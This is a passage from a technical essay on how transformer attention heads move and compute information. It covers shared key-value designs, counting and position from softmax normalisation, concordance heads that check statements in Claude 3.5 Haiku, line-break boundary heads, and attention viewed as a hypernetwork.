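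They also applied path patching to the values of the S-inhibition heads. This test changes only the values at a source and then checks the model's prediction, which the studies of filter heads and lookbacks did not do. The values at the second "John" affected the prediction, and four earlier heads clearly affected those values. Two of these heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads that attend to the word after the first.

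When the researchers patched the outputs of these earlier heads to change the position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. So the model first gathers information at the second "John" about where the name appeared before, and the S-inhibition heads then read it there, which a label such as "the value of 'John'" would not show.

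The account is incomplete in other ways. When the researchers disabled the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over their role. The experiments cover only one type of sentence in a small model. But the path patching is strong evidence about what the S-inhibition heads do in that setting, because it isolates their direct effect on the queries.

### Can one vector be both key and value?

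A model that generates text stores the keys and values of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again, which takes a lot of memory. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, calculate that a model with 2.5 billion parameters needs 648 megabytes to store them for a single text of 8,192 tokens. To save memory, designers have looked for things that heads or vectors can share.

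Attention heads can share keys and values. Grouped-query attention does this within groups of heads, and multi-query attention does it across all the heads in a layer. A source then has one advertisement and one payload for several heads. Each head still has its own output matrix, so the same value can produce different contributions to the residual stream.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores the compressed vector described earlier, $c_j$, which separate matrices expand into keys and values:

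$$c_j = W_D x_j, \quad k_j = W_{UK}\, c_j, \quad v_j = W_{UV}\, c_j$$

These formulas leave out the part of the key that carries position. The key and value come from the same source but can still represent different things. O'Neill and colleagues compared the designs in models trained on the same text.

| Design | Test loss, 2.5 billion parameters | Test loss, 6.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
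| Separate keys and values for each head | 2.389 | 2.319 |
| Grouped-query | 2.397 | 2.354 |
| Multi-query | 2.408 | 2.304 |
| Latent attention | 2.392 | 2.377 |
| Shared, with small corrections for each head | 2.376 | 2.288 |

The last row is their own design. The other rows change order with size, so small differences between them probably mean little. But sharing between heads evidently reduces accuracy only slightly.

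A stricter constraint makes a head's key and value identical. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained 300-million-parameter language models that differed only in which of the query, key and value vectors were the same.

| Design | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate query, key and value | 5.11 | |
| Key = value | 5.27 | +3.1% |
| Query = key | 5.36 | +4.9% |
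| All three the same | 6.41 | +25.4% |

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, using the same vector for each token's key and value raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent. Average accuracy on five standard tests fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that sharing the vector does little harm, because even the model with separate keys and values scored close to chance on most of the tests.

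Kayyam and colleagues say that using one vector as both query and key breaks the directionality of attention, because any two tokens then have the same score in both directions. This explains well why, in small models without a causal mask, the shared design did worse at reversing a list or swapping its halves, and why adding information about direction closed the gap. It explains the language results less well, because the causal mask already makes attention one-directional in a language model, as they note, and because 4.9 per cent is not much worse than 3.1.

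They attribute the success of shared keys and values partly to the similarity between the two in ordinary models, where the key and value matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the query and key matrices. Rewriting a head's matrices in an equivalent form would change this similarity but not the head's behavior, so the figure needs careful interpretation.

Another, simpler reason one vector can do both jobs is that the advertisement and payload can occupy different parts of it, so neither has to describe the other. Consider an induction head, whose key must identify the previous token while its value identifies the current one. Suppose the shared vector has four numbers, with the previous token in the first two and the current token in the last two. A query with zeros in its last two places matches only on the previous token, and an output matrix that has zero weights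 on the first two numbers copies only the current token. Sharing does leave less space, since separate keys and values of 64 numbers each can read up to 128 directions of the source, while a shared vector of 64 numbers can read only 64.

Other researchers remove a projection altogether. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove that under mild assumptions a transformer can replace the query, key or value matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. *Keyless Attention* (2026) drops the key projection and compares queries with values directly, which halves the storage. The paper reports performance as good as or better than standard attention's.

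Models released in 2026 also use shared keys and values. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, the 10 layers that attend to the whole text have unified keys and values, while the 50 layers limited to nearby tokens keep them separate, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. NVIDIA's documentation for a software tool, *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4_bridge*, likewise allows for a missing value projection in the whole-text layers. DeepSeek V4 also uses each stored entry as both key and value, and Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 128 query heads that share a single set of entries.

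Pooling tokens, as DeepSeek V4 does, also changes whose information a cache entry contains. Latent attention, as Raschka points out, still keeps one entry per token. DeepSeek V4 pools older tokens at a rate of 4 or 128 to one, depending on the layer, so a pooled entry is not the advertisement or payload of any single token.

Sharing a vector creates a complication with RoPE, because rotating the key now rotates the value too. vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, reports that DeepSeek V4 therefore applies an inverse rotation to the attention output. But a single rotation of the output can't undo a different rotation for every source. If it reverses the destination's $i$ turns, then in the coordinates that RoPE rotates, the result is

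$$R^{-i} \sum_j A_{ij} R^j c_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, R^{j-i} c_j$$

where $c_j$ is now the shared vector at position $j$. Unlike in an ordinary head, what the source contributes then depends on its distance from the destination.

### What remains of "payload"

In an ordinary head, "payload" still has an exact meaning, the vector $W_{OV}\, x_j$ that the head would add if it gave position $j$ all its attention. That vector depends on the head as much as on the source. In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to "Mary" just as the name-mover heads do but lower its logit. One of them is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later explained. Two heads in the same layer can therefore read the same vector at "Mary" and have opposite effects on the logit for her name.

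A value is usually described as the information a token has to offer, which fits best for heads that copy a token's identity, such as name-mover heads. Wang and colleagues tested this copying by passing the vectors at names through the name-mover heads' OV matrices. The name was among the five most likely outputs in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. A similar test would miss an S-inhibition head's main effect, which appears only when a name-mover head uses the delivered vector to compute its query.

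## Can the match itself carry the information?

An attention head's output depends on its attention weights as well as the values, so the match between queries and keys can itself carry information. Two texts can give a head the same values but different weights, and the resulting difference in output can be information that no source contains. The split into QK and OV circuits may suggest that the weights only route information already present in the values, which is close to true for heads that copy a name or a list item.

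### Counting without a count in any value

Suppose a text contains $n$ marked tokens, such as all the copies of some letter. A head gives the same score to each of them and to the first token in the text, and gives the remaining tokens such low scores that we can ignore them. The first token's value is 1 and every other value is 0. Softmax divides the weight equally among $n + 1$ tokens, so the output is

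$$r = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The output is 0.5 with one marked token, 0.25 with three and 0.1 with nine. A feed-forward layer can recover the number of marked tokens, $n$, by taking the reciprocal of the output and subtracting 1.

The values are the same in all three texts, and so is the score of each marked token. The number of marked tokens affects the output only when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentiated scores. If we froze the attention pattern and traced the output back to its sources, we would credit all of it to the first token, although the number of marked tokens determines the output's size.

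*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses this construction in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP's `selector_width` operation counts how many positions a head has selected. It adds the first position to the selection, averages a sequence that is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere over the selected positions, takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1. If the text has no start symbol, a second head must check whether the first position was already selected.

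They also trained small transformers to count how often each letter in a string occurs. With a start symbol, a one-layer, one-head model reached 100 per cent accuracy. Its attention pattern matched the RASP program's, although training had rewarded only correct answers. They judged the patterns a full match on only this one of the eight tasks, so even when a RASP program would work, a model often learns a different one. Without the start symbol, average accuracy was 99.9 per cent with two heads and 91.9 per cent with one.

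Weiss and colleagues suggest that separators and start symbols in real models may serve partly as a fixed signal for counting. An attention sink with a value near zero brings a head's output close to zero, but a start token with a larger value could indicate how many other tokens the head matched. Large counts are hard to distinguish this way, because going from one marked token to two changes the output by 0.167, while going from 99 to 100 changes it by 0.0001.

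### Position from identical keys

The same arithmetic can recover a token's position in the text. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one layer can do this even if nothing in the input encodes position. In the proof, every token has the same key, so the keys advertise nothing and any query gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to. The start marker has a value of 1, and every other token has a value of 0. The causal mask lets the token at position $t$, counting from 1, attend to exactly $t$ tokens, so the head returns $1/t$.

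Trained models do learn positional information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) used a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from internal vectors, to estimate position in language models that had no position encodings. The information appeared within the first few layers. The paper conjectures that it comes from causal attention, but a probe can't show whether the models use the $1/t$ construction or something else.

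Models with RoPE can have a similar effect. If a head's scores depend only on distance, so that $s_{ij} = f(i-j)$, its weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(f(i-j))}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} \exp(f(d))}$$

The sum in the denominator gains a term at every position, so the weights depend on absolute position even though the scores don't. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) estimates how much the causal mask contributes by removing it from three open models. In the first five positions, it attributes 49 to 80 per cent of the dependence on absolute position to the mask, depending on the model, and the rest to the residual stream, particularly the token at the start of the text. The split is approximate because it assumes that the two contributions add together. The whole effect was small beyond about 25 tokens, as we would expect, since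 one more term makes little difference to a long sum.

### Checking whether a banana is yellow

In these constructions the information comes from the number of matches, but it can also come from whether a particular pair matches. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No".

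The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from "banana", mostly from features for bananas and for nouns in general. That input didn't explain why the two prompts activated different features.

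The difference was in the heads that carried the input. The researchers call one set concordance heads and the other discordance heads. Both attend from the colour word to "banana", but the match between the two words affects their scores in opposite ways.

| Query side | Key side | Score in concordance heads | Score in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Higher | Lower |
| Red | Banana | Lower | Higher |

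The concordance heads' OV circuits turn what they read at "banana" into the feature for plausible properties, while the discordance heads' circuits turn it into the feature for discordant statements.

The word order makes this an unusually clean case. The two prompts are identical up to the colour word, and the causal mask keeps later words out of earlier vectors, so the vector at "banana" is exactly the same in both. If we take one head of each kind, "banana" contributes

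$$A^{con}\, W_{OV}^{con}\, x_{banana} + A^{dis}\, W_{OV}^{dis}\, x_{banana}$$

to the vector at the colour word. Only the two weights, $A^{con}$ and $A^{dis}$, differ between the prompts. Whatever these heads add about the truth of the statement must therefore come from the weights.

To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening a feature for red and weakening one for yellow. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate changes switched the answer from "Yes" to "No", although the values at "banana" stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the match affects the answer, at least for this prompt.

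Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer, and scaling several strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger adjustments than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers tentatively suggest that each concordance head may check a different aspect of a statement, so that the model answers "Yes" only if every check passes, while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone.

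The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Claude answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6. At "23", the query side contained features for numbers separated by intervals of 5. These interacted with the 5 to raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while their interaction with the 6 had the opposite effect. Again there was no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first. This case is weaker evidence that the attention weights carry the answer, because the token that changes here is the one being attended to, so its value vectors change too.

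Kamath and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which fits the idea that the first kind responds to agreement and the second to disagreement. They call their account preliminary. It remains unclear which properties these heads can check and exactly what their OV circuits use as input.

### How much room is left on the line

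A comparison can also produce a quantity instead of a yes or no. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. Tokens don't come labelled with their lengths, so the model must learn all these quantities.

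The model represents the character count as a position along a curve. When the researchers averaged the residual stream vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The token for each line break holds a similar representation of the width of the line it ends.

Attention heads called boundary heads compare the current line's character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and for the same width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform them, the direction for each count aligns with the direction for a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. In another, randomly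 chosen head from the same layer, the two sets of directions were almost unrelated.

A simplified version with one plane shows why the curve matters. Let a count of $i$ characters be a point on a circle at angle $i\alpha$, and a width of $k$ characters a point at angle $k\alpha$. If the QK matrix also turns one of them by $\epsilon\alpha$, the score is proportional to

$$\cos\big((k - i - \epsilon)\,\alpha\big)$$

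This score peaks when $\epsilon$ characters remain, for any line width. The formula resembles the one for RoPE, but the difference is now measured in characters, and the model has learned to represent both numbers as content. If the model instead stored each number as a length along a straight line, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 40 would then score 1,800 with a width of 45 and 6,000 with a width of 150, although only the first line is nearly full.

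One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model has several such heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes counts that a single head's output does not. Each head's average output varies almost along a single line, as we would expect if the attention weight mainly sets the size of the output, while the sum of three heads' outputs follows a curve in two dimensions. The attention weights of several heads therefore jointly encode the number of characters remaining.

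The same heads also work when another separator, such as a vertical bar, replaces the line break. The researchers suggest that the OV circuit copies the type of separator while the QK circuit handles the distance. If so, a single head can convey one fact through its value and another through its attention weight.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing the representations before and after the comparison. Replacing either the character count in early layers with the average for another count, or the later estimate of characters remaining, changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the directions for either quantity raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. The researchers didn't change the boundary heads' queries or keys directly, so the evidence for the comparison itself comes mostly from the geometry of the matrices.

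They also found that the model computes the count with a learned mechanism similar to the $1/(n+1)$ construction. Several first-layer heads attend to the previous line break at the start of a line, then gradually shift their attention to the words after it. The weight remaining on the line break thus indicates how far the line has run. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, during which its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once none of its weight is on the line break, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted upwards if the tokens it attends to are long and downwards if they are short. The attention weights therefore provide an estimate in tokens, which the values adjust for token length.

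Five first-layer heads together predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. To disturb the mechanism, the researchers inserted "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one then also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and the pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

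### Are "where" and "what" separate in trained models?

The formulas allow a head's QK and OV matrices to be unrelated, but training may link them. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such a link with multi-token transcoders, which are trained replacements for an attention layer. Each of the replacement's 100,000 features reads one direction at the source, moves to the destination through a learned mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns, and writes one direction there. The directions and the mixture are trained together.

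If the two choices were independent, features learned without regard to movement should work equally well. The researchers first compared the transcoder's features with those of a sparse autoencoder, moving each autoencoder feature through whichever head carried it most. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, which they count as weak evidence of coupling. They then fixed the features by autoencoder training and learned only how to move and write them. This did somewhat better than learning everything together when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise, it did about as well or substantially worse.

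Coupling in this sense means that the most useful units for describing attention specify both what moves and where it goes, so separate lists of payloads and requests would describe the layer poorly. It doesn't mean that the weights carry the content.

When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Some loss is unsurprising because the restricted version has less freedom, but its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens with no apparent relation. This suggests that the restriction split units the model uses. Some units may also span layers, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error.

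The researchers ask readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting. The transcoders also take their attention patterns from the original model, so they can't show how a match arises. Still, if one feature moves through several heads, each head's query is at most part of a request.

### Weights that select an operation

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, give a formula for reading several heads together. A hypernetwork is a neural network that produces the weights of another network. If we add up the outputs of all the heads in a layer and group the terms by source, the result at destination $i$ is

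$$\sum_j \Big( \sum_h A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h \Big) x_j$$

where $h$ labels the heads. The expression in brackets is a matrix applied to the source's vector. All pairs of positions share the same OV matrices, so the list of attention weights across heads determines which mixture of them each pair gets. In this reading, the list of weights is a code that selects an operation.

Suppose one head's OV matrix copies a source's vector $x$ and another's reverses its sign. If the heads' attention weights on the source are 0.9 and 0.1, the source contributes $0.8x$. If the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the same source, with the same vector, contributes $-0.8x$. The concordance and discordance heads are another example, since their weights determine which of two conversions the model applies to "banana".

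To test whether the weights work as such a code, Schug and colleagues used a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people infer rules from a grid of figures. The models received eight panels of numbers and had to predict the ninth. A quarter of the possible rule combinations never appeared in training. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the rule from the weights that the final token gave to itself in each head. The classifier also worked on the unseen combinations, especially in later layers. The source and destination were the same token in every measurement, so the differences between rules can't come from looking at different sources.

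Single-head models, which can only scale one operation up or down, did noticeably worse on the unseen combinations. A layer modified to strengthen the hypernetwork mechanism did better than standard attention when models were small or had less training data.

The evidence that models use the code is less direct than the formula, because a classifier can find information that the model ignores. The paper tests only models trained from scratch on controlled tasks and leaves open whether large pretrained models form similar codes. It also cites earlier findings that some layers of a trained model can be reduced to one or a few heads with little loss, so those layers can't depend much on combinations of heads.

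### Is a comparison still a request?

A defender of the communicative reading could reply that a comparison is a request with a yes-or-no answer. On this reading, the query at "yellow" is a request for something yellow, the key at "banana" is an advertisement that bananas are yellow, and a large attention weight means yes. This fairly describes the QK side of a concordance head. The destination still supplies one half of the match and the source supplies the other, and the steering experiment changed the answer by changing what the query matched.

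But then the answer is no longer in the payload. The value at "banana" is the same whether the statement is true or false, and each head's OV circuit converts it in the same way whenever the head attends there. The output is informative only because the head attends there in some cases and not in others. Such a head is better described as a detector than as a delivery service. The discordance heads make this reply even harder to defend, because the query at "red" would have to request something that the colour does not fit.

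The reply also doesn't cover counting. A query can test whether each token is marked, but every marked token matches it equally well, however many others there are. In the proof about position, all the keys are identical, so every token matches equally well. The result depends on how many tokens share the weight, which isn't a property of any query or key. The estimate of characters remaining poses a different problem, because the model has to combine the weights of several boundary heads to get it, and no single head's query tests for how much room is left.
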